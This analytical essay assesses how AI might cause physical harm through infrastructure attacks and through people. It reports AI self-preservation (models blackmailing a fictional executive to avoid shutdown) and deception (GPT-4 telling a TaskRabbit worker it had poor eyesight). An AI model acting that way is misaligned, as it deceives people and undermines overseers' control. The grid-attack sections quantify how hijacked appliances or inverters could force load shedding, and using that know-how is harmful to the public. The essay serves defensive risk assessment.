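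The size of the tank limits the total amount of chemical the pump can add. At large plants, the guidelines limit the tank that feeds the pump to 30 hours' supply. At four times the normal rate, that would run out in seven and a half hours. Small plants that draw from wells usually have a tank with a week's supply, which would last 42 hours at that rate. The smallest plants therefore have the weakest protection of this kind, and usually the fewest staff to notice a problem.

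The Oldsmar incident did not test any of these limits, because the operator corrected the setting within minutes. It may not have been an attack. CyberScoop's *Did someone really hack into the Oldsmar, Florida, water treatment plant?* reports that the FBI could not confirm a break-in, and that Braithwaite later called the incident a "non-event" probably caused by the same employee who was praised for catching it. WaterISAC, which shares security information among water utilities, had suggested early on that it might be a typing error. An operator who meant to enter 111 but left the last two zeros of the old setting in place would have entered 11,100. The sheriff's office told CyberScoop that the case was still open.

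Dosing limits sometimes fail, and accidents elsewhere are better evidence of how well they work. In April 2007 a malfunction at the plant in Spencer, Massachusetts, put too much lye in the water (CBS News' *Lye In Water Blamed For Burns, Rashes*). Nearly 100 people needed treatment for minor burns and rashes, according to WBUR's *Spencer Water OK to Drink* (2007). In Oxford, Massachusetts, a faulty valve let too much of a similar chemical into the supply in 2021. WaterWorld's *Mass. penalizes Aquarion Water Company for drinking water violation* reports that Aquarion began to investigate after a customer complained of "slippery" water and a rash. In both towns, as in Hooper Bay, the bad water reached people before anyone stopped it.

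Retired admiral Mark Montgomery, who ran a federal commission on cyber defence, doubted that Oldsmar's alarms would have stopped a better attacker. He told ProPublica that someone who could break into the lye controls could probably break into the alarms too. The objection is a good one if the alarms run on the same computers as the controls, but it doesn't apply to the limit set by a pump's size, or to an alarm with its own sensor and no network link. WaterISAC had already advised utilities to install independent safety systems for this reason, according to its *Malicious Actor Compromises U.S. Water Treatment Plant, Changes Chemical Level*.

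In Scientific American's *How Hackers Tried to Add Dangerous Lye into a City's Water Supply*, the security scholar Ben Buchanan distinguishes security, which keeps intruders out of the computers or limits what they can do there, from safety, which means the equipment won't endanger people even if somebody instructs it to.

### TRITON, an attack on a safety system

Refineries and chemical plants can become dangerous faster than an operator can react, so many have a safety system with its own sensors and controllers. In 2017 attackers using malicious software known as TRITON reached the safety system of a Saudi refinery complex, which Hart Energy's *Russian Agents Charged Targeting US Nuclear Plant, Saudi Oil Refinery* identifies as Petro Rabigh.

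Automation World's *Cyber Attack Hits Safety System in Critical Infrastructure* summarises an investigation by the security company FireEye. The attackers got into the computer that engineers used to program the safety controllers and tried to replace the controllers' programs. Each controller had a physical key switch that could block such changes, but someone had reportedly left it in the position that allowed them. The controllers ran the same program on several processors and checked that the copies agreed. When a check failed, some controllers shut the plant down, and nobody was hurt.

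According to Purdue cyberTAP's *The Triton Malware Attack*, the plant had already shut down once a couple of months earlier, but the owners called in investigators only after the second shutdown. The first shutdown did not lead anyone to find the attackers, so they had another chance. The Polish heat plant's staff made a similar mistake in 2025 when they blamed contractors for an attack.

In June 2021 American prosecutors charged an employee of a Russian defence research institute with taking part. TechTarget's *US indicts Russian nationals for critical infrastructure attacks* reports that they alleged the conspirators meant to gain the ability to damage the refinery and injure people nearby. The indictment was unsealed in March 2022, and no court has tried the case.

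The safety system still protected the plant partly because the attackers made a mistake. If their code had passed the check, the plant might have kept running with a safety system that no longer worked. Even then, nobody would have been hurt until something else went wrong, either by accident or because the attackers also interfered with the normal controls. An attacker who wants to injure people at such a plant without waiting for an accident has to compromise both the safety system and the normal controls.

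That advantage disappears if the same program contains both the safe limits and the normal controls, as it did at the unnamed site described in the American advisory of April 2026.

Shutting down is also a better safeguard for a refinery than for a utility. Stopping a refinery loses money but makes its neighbours safer, while stopping a heating plant in January keeps its workers safe but leaves its customers without heat. Utilities therefore need some way to keep operating after their automatic controls fail.

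### Running a plant by hand

The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Cape May, Woodbine water systems targeted in cyberattack* (2026) reports that attacks on 27 July 2026 affected the water systems of two New Jersey towns for about 12 hours, but the water never stopped and stayed safe to drink. In Cape May, hackers changed the network address of the water department's computer and locked officials out. In Woodbine, staff lost contact with the monitoring system and restored it manually a few hours later.

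The state described two such attacks on 5 August without naming the towns. In a statement quoted in ABC13's *New Jersey water utilities targeted in cyberattacks widely believed linked to Iran* (2026), it said that staff "shifted quickly to manual operations". Cape May's mayor, Zack Mullock, said that most of his town's system is not automated or online and that this "really saved us".

Cape May, New Jersey, was a fairly easy test because no pump stopped there. Workers in Braham, Minnesota, faced a harder test because they had to restart a stopped pump by hand while the town drew on its tank.

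In the water tower example, manual operation needs a switch on the pump's own panel that bypasses the PLC, and a water level gauge that works without the PLC. Someone also has to stay on site or keep coming back. If the town uses enough water to lower the level by half a metre an hour, the two metres between the set points last four hours, so someone has to refill the tank every few hours, day and night.

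The utility in Cavendish, Vermont, has two operators, but keeping one person on duty around the clock takes 168 hours a week, which is more than four full-time jobs. Small utilities like this are common. *The US needs a real plan to defend its water systems* (2026), an opinion article in CyberScoop, says about 45,000 American water systems serve 3,300 people or fewer.

Manual operation also depends on skills that people lose if they never use them. *Cyber-Informed Engineering Water Booster Pump Station Case Study Slides* (Lampe and Wright, 2024) describes a pumping station whose staff are used to adjusting the chlorine by hand. The supplier offers to let them do it remotely. If they accept, they will stop visiting the chlorine tank and might not notice if it runs empty while the screen still shows it as full. The utility in this example has a contract for enough staff to run the station by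 hand for two weeks, after which it would have to arrange emergency staffing.

Idaho National Laboratory describes most US water systems as decades old, with analogue equipment that makes it easy to return to manual operation (Menser, 2025, *Securing water systems against cyber-threats*). It expects this advantage to be temporary, because utilities usually install digital controls when they replace worn-out parts. A utility can keep the hand switches when it modernises, but it has to pay for them and train people to use them.

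### Removing dangerous outcomes by design

The laboratory's own approach, *cyber-informed engineering*, assumes that a determined attacker will get in. Engineers list the worst things an intruder could do with a plant's controls, then change the plant so that those things can't happen or would do little damage. Kevin Morley of the American Water Works Association similarly told McLaughlin that attackers are like hurricanes, which a utility can't stop but can prepare for.

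Lampe and Wright apply the method to their pumping station, which a company monitors and controls through a cloud service. The service has good security, and an ordinary review would probably approve it. The engineers ask what would happen if the security failed. In the worst case they find, an attacker damages the pumps by misusing their on and off controls, which could put the station out of action for 18 months.

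The engineers' main remedy is a timer relay, which limits how soon a pump can restart. The relay has no network link, so the limit applies even when an attacker controls everything else. The engineers also choose pumps that can only be on or off, instead of pumps with a networked drive that varies their speed. An attacker can still interrupt the supply by turning all the pumps off, but staff can then go to the station and turn them back on. With this design, an intrusion that could have taken 18 months to recover from causes very little loss.

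The approach has drawbacks. A variable-speed drive can save energy and is gentler on pipes, so the simpler pump is not always better. Engineers also have to anticipate the dangerous outcome. Lampe and Wright's station is a teaching example, and there is not yet good evidence on how much the approach reduces harm in real attacks. Idaho now gives water systems extra credit for including the approach in state grant applications, and Menser reports that 45% of the utilities that responded in one funding round planned to do so.

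### How fast a grid can fail

An electricity grid can't run by hand from one second to the next, because supply has to match demand all the time. If demand suddenly exceeds supply, the difference comes at first from the motion of the heavy generators spinning in power stations. They slow down, and the frequency of the grid falls with them. The initial rate is:

f0 × ΔP / (2 × H × S)

- f0 is the normal frequency, which is 60 hertz (Hz) in North America and 50 Hz in Europe.
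- ΔP is the sudden gap between supply and demand, in gigawatts (GW).
- H is the inertia constant, the number of seconds for which the generators could supply their full rated output from their motion alone.
- S is the combined rating of those generators, in gigavolt-amperes (GVA), a unit of electrical capacity similar to the gigawatt.

Suppose 3 GW of extra demand appears at once on a 60 Hz grid with H of 4 seconds and S of 50 GVA. The generators hold 4 × 50 = 200 gigajoules of energy in their motion, and the extra demand takes 3 gigajoules, or 1.5%, in the first second. The energy of a spinning object is proportional to the square of its speed, so the speed falls by half that percentage, or 0.75%. The grid's frequency therefore falls at 0.45 Hz per second.

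Many North American grids begin load shedding, the automatic disconnection of some customers, at about 59.3 Hz. If nothing else responded, the frequency in the example would fall by the necessary 0.7 Hz in about 1.6 seconds. No operator could react in that time, but several automatic responses can:

- Some electric motors slow down with the grid and use slightly less power.
- Batteries can add power within a fraction of a second.
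- Some large industrial customers accept payment to let a relay disconnect them when the frequency drops.
- Power stations automatically admit more steam, gas or water to their turbines, which takes several seconds to have most of its effect.

In Texas, the fastest reserves must respond within a quarter of a second once the frequency reaches 59.85 Hz, and industrial customers disconnect within half a second at 59.7 Hz. In the example, the frequency would reach those levels after about 0.3 and 0.7 seconds, so both could act before general load shedding began. Whether they would be enough depends on how much reserve the operator had bought. The Texas operator plans for a sudden loss of about 2.8 GW, and operators in continental Europe, where the grid is much larger, plan for 3 GW.

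If the reserves are not enough, relays at substations disconnect customers in stages. Under the scheme that Texas used for many years, the first stage cut off 5% of demand, and two later stages cut off another 10% each. With 50 GW of demand, the first stage would close 2.5 GW of the 3 GW gap. This can save the grid, but the customers it disconnects lose power, and they may include the owner of the house with no internet connection.

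### Hijacked appliances, chargers and solar panels

An attacker might create such a gap without breaking into an electricity company. In 2016, malicious software called Mirai took over roughly 600,000 cameras, routers and similar devices. Those devices use little power, but the same number of 5-kilowatt electric water heaters, switched on at once, would add 3 gigawatts of demand.

Saleh Soltan, Prateek Mittal and Vincent Poor simulated this possibility in *BlackIoT* (2018). On a small test network, a 30% increase in demand, which would take about 90,000 air conditioners or 18,000 water heaters, made all the generators disconnect. In a simulation of the Polish grid at its 2008 summer peak, a 1% increase, which they estimated would take about 210,000 air conditioners, overloaded lines one after another until the grid could no longer supply 86% of demand.

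Bing Huang, Alvaro Cardenas and Ross Baldick (2019) replied in *Not Everything is Dark and Gloomy*. They simulated a North American regional grid with more than 5,000 nodes, modelled its protective equipment in detail, and tested stronger attacks than those in the earlier paper. Some attacks split the grid or triggered load shedding, but the protections let it withstand a large variety of attacks without a general blackout.

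The reply is more convincing on large blackouts. Operators normally run a grid so that it can lose any one line or power station without a chain of failures, and if demand 1% above forecast were enough to collapse a grid, collapses would be common. Britain's grid coped with a surge of about 2.8 GW in 1990, when millions of people put the kettle on after a World Cup semi-final, though its operators had expected the surge and it built up over minutes. But according to both papers, hijacked appliances could cut off some people's power, and even load shedding could endanger someone who depends on a ventilator.

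*MaDIoT 2.0* (2022), by Tohid Shekari, Cardenas and Raheem Beyah, showed a limit of the 2019 result. It found that the usual protections work less well against an attacker who knows the state of the grid and switches devices only where and when it is least stable. The attacker would need good information about the grid and control of many devices in the right area.

An attacker could gather enough devices more easily by using car chargers, because each one uses so much power. At 7 kilowatts each, about 430,000 home chargers would add or remove 3 GW of demand. Since 2022, rules in Great Britain have required new home chargers to wait for a random time, normally up to ten minutes, before they respond to a scheduled change. A 3 GW change spread evenly over ten minutes is 5 megawatts a second, which a grid can follow far more easily than a sudden jump. But the delay is part of the charger's software,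 so an attacker who could replace the software could remove the delay.

An attacker could also create a gap between electricity supply and demand by switching off solar inverters. In its *SUN:DOWN* research (2025), the security company Forescout reported 46 new flaws in products from three large manufacturers. It estimated that an attacker would need to control about 4.5 GW of solar power, less than 2% of the roughly 270 GW installed in Europe, to bring the continent's grid frequency down to 49 Hz, where load shedding starts. This assumes that the hijacked panels are producing at full power. The attacker would need many more panels on a cloudy day and would have no solar supply to cut at night.

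Load shedding also can't stop every kind of collapse. During the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal, the relays disconnected customers as planned, but the grid collapsed anyway because the voltage was too high, and disconnecting customers tends to raise it further. That failure was an accident, but it is a reason not to treat the 2019 simulations as proof that no attack could cause a general blackout.

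### How long repairs take

How long it takes to restore a supply depends mostly on whether the equipment still works. If an attacker has only opened switches or changed settings, staff can reverse the changes once they find them. If a large machine is broken, the utility has to install a spare or wait for a new one.

| What is wrong | What restores the supply | Times in known cases or estimates |
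|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers are open | Staff close them by hand | One to six hours in Ukraine in 2015 |
| Controllers have stopped or have wrong settings | Staff run the plant by hand, then reset the controllers | A couple of hours in Braham, almost two days in Lviv |
| A whole grid has collapsed | Operators restart power stations and reconnect areas in stages | About ten hours in Spain and Portugal |
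| Substation equipment is damaged | Crews repair it or send power by another route | About four days in Moore County, North Carolina |
| A large pump or transformer is beyond repair | The utility installs a spare or orders a replacement | 18 months for the pumps in Lampe and Wright's example, and up to four years for a transformer |

In December 2022, gunfire damaged two substations in Moore County and cut off power to about 45,000 customers. Physical damage does not always cause a blackout. In 2013, gunmen damaged 17 transformers at the Metcalf substation in California, but the electricity company avoided a major outage by rerouting power. Repairs took 27 days.

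A remote attacker can wreck heavy machinery with commands alone, though they can't fire a rifle. In a 2007 test known as Aurora, Idaho National Laboratory destroyed a 27-ton diesel generator by sending commands to the equipment that connected it to the grid. In 2014 Germany's federal cybersecurity agency reported that attackers had interfered with the controls of a steelworks, which prevented staff from shutting down a blast furnace properly and caused massive damage. No cyberattack is known to have destroyed a large transformer, though those who attacked Kyiv's power grid in 2016 may have tried to make such damage possible.

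Large transformers are the hardest part of a grid to replace. They change the voltage of electricity so that it can travel long distances. One can weigh several hundred tons, manufacturers build most to order, and only a few factories can make the largest. In 2024 an advisory council to the US president reported waits of 80 to 210 weeks. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie put the average wait at 128 weeks in 2025.

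Losing one transformer seldom causes an outage that long, because grids usually have other routes for power and utilities keep some spares. But an attacker could damage more transformers in one region than the spares can replace. Utilities can share spares, but moving one may require special railway wagons and road permits. In a 2012 test, the US Department of Homeland Security and its partners moved a set of transformers designed for quick replacement from St Louis to Houston and had them working in less than a week.

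## Harm through people who act on an AI's words or money

To damage a pump or a transformer over a network, an attacker needs equipment that accepts commands. A person who reads a message on a phone can pick up any object in the house, including those that nobody can command remotely. Suppose the power fails in winter, and the owner of the disconnected house asks a chatbot whether a charcoal grill can safely heat the living room:

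1. The chatbot wrongly answers that it can, as long as a window is slightly open.
2. The owner brings the grill inside and lights it.
3. Carbon monoxide poisons the people in the room, as it did in Texas homes in 2021.

The grill receives no data, and the phone cannot hurt anyone by itself. Unlike an attack on a pump, this path requires a person to decide to act, and they may decide not to.

People may act because they trust the advice, believe a lie, want the money, or have been persuaded or frightened. The evidence is very uneven, and strongest for bad advice that nobody meant to be harmful.

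### Advice followed in good faith

In 2025, doctors described a 60-year-old man in Seattle who had accidentally poisoned himself. He had read that table salt (sodium chloride) was bad for him and, after consulting ChatGPT, replaced it for three months with sodium bromide he had bought online. He went to an emergency department because he thought his neighbour was poisoning him.

Bromide resembles chloride closely enough to take its place in the body, where it disrupts the brain's electrical activity. The man's bromide level was roughly 230 times the normal range, according to Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma*. He had hallucinations, refused water offered to him and tried to escape from the hospital. He recovered after three weeks of treatment.

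It is less clear what ChatGPT told him. The doctors' report, quoted in 404 Media's *Guy Gives Himself 19th Century Psychiatric Illness After Consulting With ChatGPT*, says he had read on ChatGPT that bromide could replace chloride, "though likely for other purposes, such as cleaning". The answer may therefore have been correct about cleaning but dangerous to apply to his diet. BOOM's *Study Links ChatGPT Diet Advice To Rare Case Of Bromide Toxicity* reports that the doctors could not verify the conversation. When they asked ChatGPT a similar question, it also suggested bromide and gave no health warning. This makes the man's account more believable, but a test of a chatbot from 2025 or earlier is weak evidence about current ones.

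A psychiatrist writing in Psychiatric Times (*Bromine and Bromism*, 2025) thought the press had made too much of the AI's role. People poison themselves with bromide without a chatbot's help. One of her own patients drank six or seven bottles a day of a stomach remedy that then contained it. She also noted that the Seattle man already distilled his own water because he feared contamination, so he may have been unusually ready to try something like this. Both points reduce the chatbot's share of the blame, but ChatGPT still seems to have given him the name of a substance he might not have thought of himself.

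The man designed the experiment himself, ordered the chemical and ate it every day for three months. A pharmacist, a doctor or a warning from the seller could have stopped him at any point in that time. The chatbot could also have asked why he wanted to know. According to Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'*, ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, responded by pointing to its terms of service, which say that its services are not intended for diagnosing or treating any health condition.

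Bad advice can involve household objects too. In December 2021, a ten-year-old girl in the United States asked Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, for a challenge. It suggested an internet dare involving a coin and a live electrical plug. Her mother, who was in the room, shouted "no", and Amazon then fixed the error.

In September 2022, Philip Paxson died when he drove alone off a bridge in North Carolina that had collapsed nine years earlier. His family sued Google, alleging that Google Maps had directed him across it even though people had reported the collapse. Navigation software is not a chatbot, but either could cause harm through a driver who follows its directions, even in a car with no modem, if the driver has a phone. A barrier across the road would have protected Paxson whatever his phone showed, but there was none that night.

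Bad repair advice is one of the few plausible ways software could contribute to an injury from the petrol mower. The owner should disconnect the spark plug before cleaning or sharpening the blade, because turning the blade by hand can start the engine. If a chatbot left out that step, the owner could lose fingers. The manual and the label on the mower usually carry the same warning, so the owner would also have to miss or ignore both.

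An attacker could give bad advice on purpose, but this would be a poor way to harm a chosen person. The victim would have to ask a question to which a wrong answer is dangerous, have the necessary object or substance, believe the answer and not check it with anyone. A common error in a popular chatbot is a bigger danger, because so many people use the chatbot that a few will meet all of those conditions by chance.

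### Deception

An attacker can deceive someone without waiting for them to ask a question. The false story has to be believable and reach someone who will act on it before checking.

OpenAI's 2023 report on its model GPT-4 describes a small example from a test set up by researchers. The model asked a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs, to solve a picture puzzle that a website was using to keep out bots. The worker asked whether it was a robot. The model replied that it had poor eyesight, and the worker, who had no way to check this, solved the puzzle.

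*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that people are generally bad at noticing false claims in a text conversation. Participants discussed British policy issues with an AI or another person, and the share of their partner's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether they felt the partner had lied or made things up. People may be better at noticing false claims about physical dangers, because someone who reads that their boiler is safe may be able to smell gas or hear an alarm, while most people cannot check a statistic about immigration in the middle of a chat.

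Fraudsters have stolen large sums of money by faking voices and faces. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video call with computer-generated imitations of senior colleagues. The money was gone by the time the employee checked with head office and discovered the fraud.

A false message can lead to someone's death even if nothing in their home is connected to the internet. In December 2017, Tyler Barriss phoned the authorities in Wichita, Kansas, from Los Angeles and pretended to be a gunman holding his family hostage. Police surrounded the address he gave, and an officer shot Andrew Finch, who had come to the door unarmed and had nothing to do with the dispute that led to the call. No AI was involved, but Barriss used only a phone line and a false story, and an AI with network access could have both.

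The police were the human intermediaries in that case, and they could have prevented the death by finding out more before anyone fired. Police in Seattle now let residents who fear such calls register their address, so that officers know a report may be false. Investigators traced Barriss quickly, and a judge sentenced him to 20 years in prison. Such a sentence may deter people from making these calls, but it would not deter an AI that does not care about being caught.

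### Payment

A payment can get someone to do a job they have no other reason to do. An AI that hires a person needs money, a worker in the right place, clear instructions and a way to check that the worker followed them.

RentAHuman, a website launched in February 2026, offers to supply all of these except the money. Software agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) can use it to advertise jobs and hire people. RentAHuman's *Hire humans for any task* advertises more than 787,000 profiles, and the site holds payments until the work is done. Its founders also describe real uses, and a company profile from the start-up investor Y Combinator mentions in-store photographs, recordings of household chores for training robots, and a laundromat that an AI manages.

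Independent reports found much less activity, at least at first. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, examined 303 listings two weeks after the launch. The listings had places for 12,049 workers, and the study reports that 0.8% of them were filled, although its other figures imply about 2.4%. A reporter for *WIRED* offered to work for $5 an hour and earned nothing in two days, according to The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing*. One agent offered him $110 to deliver flowers and sent him ten messages in 24 hours when he hesitated.

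The German newspaper *Die Zeit* reportedly found no completed bookings in February and more than 400,000 duplicates among 500,000 profiles. This account comes from *The AI story that was too good to be true* (2026), a blog post by Artificial Studio, which sells AI tools, so it warrants some caution.

By the end of May there were more jobs, but people had posted most of them. YeckehZaare (2026), in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, classified 779 listings:

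| Feature | Listings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Posted by an account labelled "human" | 676 | 87% |
| Posted by an account labelled as an agent or bot | 72 | 9% |
| Required a physical action | 378 | 49% |
| Already cancelled | 404 | 52% |

The labels come from the users or the website, and outsiders can't verify them. The 72 agent or bot listings came from only 20 account names. Two rival websites had one listing in total.

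People have since completed some jobs. *Hire a human* (Pérez Colomé, 2026) reports that someone in Budapest earned $70 for spending two hours holding a sign that read "An AI hired me for this job." The client was a human artist who wanted to test the website. In Porto, someone earned €9 for walking slowly in circles outside the city hall for ten minutes and filming it. The listing didn't include a reason.

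The Porto job is more useful evidence than the Budapest one because it shows that a stranger will do something pointless for a small payment without knowing why. It does not show that the same person would have done something dangerous. The founder of RentAHuman told Pérez Colomé that most listings come from people who run or use agents, so a human may have thought of the Porto job too.

There is better evidence that people will commit crimes for someone they know only online. In March 2024, a group of men set fire to a warehouse in east London that held supplies for Ukraine. Nobody was hurt. Dylan Earl, who organised the attack, had made contact with Russia's Wagner Group over the messaging app Telegram and expected to be paid. An AI would also have to recruit people from a distance, but Wagner's representatives had a reputation, a cause that appealed to Earl and the backing of a state.

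The police soon caught the men, partly because of the messages and videos on their phones. People who pay for a job done far away usually want proof that it was done, and that proof is also evidence of the crime. In YeckehZaare's sample, 37% of listings asked for a photograph, 27% for a video and 31% for something that identified the worker. An AI that asked for less proof would leave less evidence, but workers could cheat it more easily.

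Websites can also screen the jobs. Mehta and Deshkumar tested seven simple rules, such as looking for certain words, on the listings they had collected. The rules flagged 52 listings, and only one of them was harmless. They warn that a careful client could reword a listing to get past such rules. The workers had little information for judging clients, because the website's data labelled almost every client as human, including those that had posted through software.

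The law is also unclear about who is responsible. An AI agent has no legal identity, so JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) raises the question of who the worker has a contract with and whom an injured person could sue. This may make compensation harder to get, but a worker who knowingly hurts somebody still commits a crime, even if an AI paid for it.

### Agents with a budget and staff

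A few companies let AI agents spend money directly. Andon Labs, a start-up in San Francisco, signed the lease on a café in Stockholm and gave an agent called Mona a budget and full authority to run it, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026). The company also opened a shop in San Francisco in April 2026, with an agent called Luna managing its human staff.

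In August the shop dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna recommended the dismissal, and people at Andon Labs reviewed it and carried it out (Pandey, 2026, *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*). Headlines nevertheless reported that an AI had fired someone. Luna had also forgotten the lateness policy it had written (Stan, 2026, *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*). Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for the shop except to promote Andon Labs.

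These experiments are still evidence that employees will take everyday instructions from software. They are weaker evidence that employees would follow harmful ones, because the staff know that a real company employs them and that they can complain to a person there. An agent's ability to buy things adds less danger than it may seem to, because somebody still has to open the parcel and use what is inside, and sellers of some dangerous goods have to check the buyer's identity or licence.

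### Events that people attended

*If Anyone Builds It* attributes a non-existent Halloween parade to a language model. This seems to be the Dublin parade of 31 October 2024, when a large crowd filled O'Connell Street after a website listed a parade there and people shared the listing widely on social media. The website's owner, Nazir Ali, blamed human error and said his staff had used ChatGPT only to help with the writing.

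By that account, AI played a small part in the mistake, and no AI planned the gathering or tried to deceive anyone. Ali had a reason to play down the use of AI, but the gathering happened mainly because nobody checked the listing and so many people shared it. An ordinary typing error could have had the same result.

The site's other example, an interactive storytelling event, gives AI a larger role. It appears to refer to AI Village, a public experiment in which several language models work together on computers. In June 2025 the models planned an event in a San Francisco park, with a goal of 100 guests. About 23 came, and a human volunteer ran it on the day. The guests knew that AI systems had invited them, and went partly for that reason. The event shows that software can bring people to a place, but these guests risked nothing by going.

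### Persuasion and coercion

Persuasion differs from deception because the person may know exactly what they are doing. The AI has to change what they want or make them too frightened to refuse.

Hackenburg and colleagues ran the most demanding tests of AI's persuasive ability, with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In one experiment, people rated their agreement with a policy before and after discussing it by text with an AI or a skilled debater. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, had chosen the topics, and could earn cash prizes. They shifted people's ratings by about 8 points on a 100-point scale, while AI shifted them by about 13.

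Much of AI's advantage came from how much it could write. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human message length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had extra coaching.

In another experiment, participants who had received a £1 bonus could give any part of it to Save the Children. Talking with professional fundraisers raised the average gift by about 7p, and talking with AI raised it by about 21p, compared with chatting about something unrelated. When the researchers offered another chance to donate about four and a half months later, they could not detect any remaining effect of either conversation.

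Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested AI persuasion in conditions closer to everyday use. They gave 3,160 American voters a chatbot for ordinary tasks. After four weeks, one group's chatbot began to argue against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It did so only when there was a natural opening in the conversation.

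After eight weeks, the covert version had moved support for basic income by about 1 percentage point, with a margin of error that included zero. In another group, a single openly persuasive conversation moved support by 21 points. The covert version failed largely because the subject rarely came up. Even after the researchers added economic news and topic suggestions to the app, the chatbot never mentioned basic income to 40% of the users in the covert group.

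The two studies are compatible. Both found that AI can change people's minds when they take part in a conversation about the subject. Velez and colleagues add that people seldom have such conversations unprompted, which matters more for elections than for an attacker who can write to people directly and needs only one to agree.

Neither study measured whether AI could persuade anyone to hurt another person. Participants stated an opinion or gave away part of a pound that the researchers had just given them. Giving to charity is legal and socially approved, and it makes most people feel better about themselves, whereas most people think assault is wrong and could go to prison for it. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite earlier work in which AI's effect on people's attitudes did not predict its effect on their behaviour, and going from an opinion about taxes to violence would be a much larger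 step.

The averages could also hide a few people who become violent. If one user in a million did so because of a chatbot, a study of 3,160 people would almost certainly include none of them, but a service with 100 million users would have about a hundred.

Court cases provide some evidence about people who act on an AI's words. On Christmas Day 2021, police arrested Jaswant Singh Chail in the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow, before he hurt anyone. He had told a chatbot on the app Replika that he planned to kill the Queen, and its replies had encouraged him. But he was mentally ill, and had been trying to get close to the royal family before he first used the app.

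In August 2025 a man in Connecticut killed his mother and then himself. Her estate sued OpenAI that December, alleging that ChatGPT had strengthened his delusion that she was plotting against him. Other families have sued AI companies over suicides that they say chatbots encouraged. The chatbot's influence is hard to separate from an existing illness in such cases, but the cases are more relevant to physical harm than any experiment on political opinions. None of them required the AI to have a goal, and a chatbot that agrees too readily with its users may be enough to contribute to this kind of harm.

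Psychologists have tested whether people will hurt a stranger on instruction, though not with an AI giving the instructions. In Stanley Milgram's experiments at Yale in the early 1960s, an experimenter ordered volunteers to give another person what appeared to be electric shocks. In the best-known version, about two-thirds continued to the highest level. When the experimenter left the room and gave the orders by telephone, only about a fifth did, and some volunteers lied about the strength of the shocks they were giving. Historians have since questioned how many volunteers thought the shocks were real. Still, the drop suggests that people are much less likely to obey someone who isn't in the room, which would always be the case for an AI with only network access.

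An AI could also try to coerce someone with a threat instead of claiming authority. In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that models from several companies blackmailed a fictional executive in a simulated office, threatening to reveal his affair so that he would not shut them down. The test showed that models could write such a threat, but not that a real person would give in to it. A blackmailer needs a secret that the victim badly wants to keep, and has to convince the victim that obeying will end the matter. The victim can go to the police, or remove the threat by telling the secret to the people concerned.

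### The book's reply and the objections to it

If Anyone Builds It argues that being digital "isn't much of a limitation" for an AI that can talk to users or reach the internet, because it could pay, blackmail or trick people into helping, or simply ask them. The site's main evidence that asking could work is how users reacted when OpenAI withdrew its model GPT-4o in 2025. Many demanded it back, which surprised some of the company's researchers. The model had made no effort to win supporters, and the site suggests that a smart AI could do more if it tried.

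The GPT-4o episode is weak evidence that people would do harm for an AI. Those users were asking a company to restore a product they liked, and most risked nothing by complaining. The site gives no estimate of how many would have broken a law or hurt someone.

Most people would probably refuse a request to cause harm, but an AI can easily send thousands of messages, so a high rate of refusal does not protect everyone. The ratio of people who report the request to people who accept it matters more. Suppose, in a hypothetical case, that for every 1,000 people asked, one agrees to do something dangerous and ten tell the police. The AI would find its helper, but the police would have ten reports with messages or payment details to follow. Whether they could stop the helper in time would depend on how quickly they connected the reports.

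An attacker would find it harder to hurt one particular householder, because the helper would have to live nearby or be willing to travel. The householder might also notice a stranger at the door. A neighbour or relative could be easier to reach, but would usually have more reason to refuse and could phone to check the story.

These defences all depend on somebody noticing a problem. The man in Seattle took bromide for three months without suspecting that anything was wrong, and the person who walked in circles in Porto had no obvious reason to refuse the job or report it.

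## What AI systems can now do against industrial controls

An AI that attacks a utility's controls directly doesn't need a willing helper, but it does need a hacker's skills and some of a plant engineer's knowledge. Evidence about those skills grew quickly in 2026. News reports often confuse AI that helps human attackers, AI that plans an attack in a test, and AI that carries out an attack unaided. The first two matter mostly for misuse by people. A misaligned AI that nobody was directing would have to carry out the whole attack itself.

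### Help for human attackers

In August 2026, five American agencies warned that hackers were using AI to write programs for attacking PLCs made by Siemens. The National Security Agency (NSA), the Department of Energy (DOE), CISA, the FBI and the EPA issued the warning in advisory AA26-231A.

NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026) mostly describes preparation by hackers. They looked for internet-exposed controllers with old software or weak passwords. They used AI-written scripts, disguised as ordinary monitoring tools, that could read and change the data in a controller. The agencies judged that the hackers were probably studying particular sites and improving their tools to cause disruption later. The main targets were in manufacturing, energy, water, chemicals, food and commercial buildings.

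The agencies did not say who the hackers were. The United States was at war with Iran at the time, but the advisory does not mention Iran, and the NSA did not immediately answer a question about who was responsible, according to CyberScoop's *AI-fueled attacks pose ‘active threat’ to water*. The agencies also did not report that the hackers had stopped a plant or hurt anyone. The Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI summarised the activity as mainly reconnaissance and testing, with no confirmed destructive attacks.

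Michael Garcia, a former CISA official, wrote on LinkedIn that the advisory was the first he had seen from CISA on hackers using AI scripts against operational technology. He also noted that the recommended defences were all familiar, which makes sense because the weaknesses were too. According to the agencies, AI was "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required" to write working tools, but the hackers used those tools on known flaws and badly protected devices. CISA similarly expects software that automates attacks with AI to change the speed and scale of attacks but not their tactics (Ampyx Cyber's *AI Attacks on OT*).

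Speed and scale still matter because they affect which targets are worth attacking. Few people can attempt an attack that takes a specialist several weeks, and they will probably save it for a valuable target. If a beginner can do the same in an afternoon, a town of 1,700 people becomes worth attacking.

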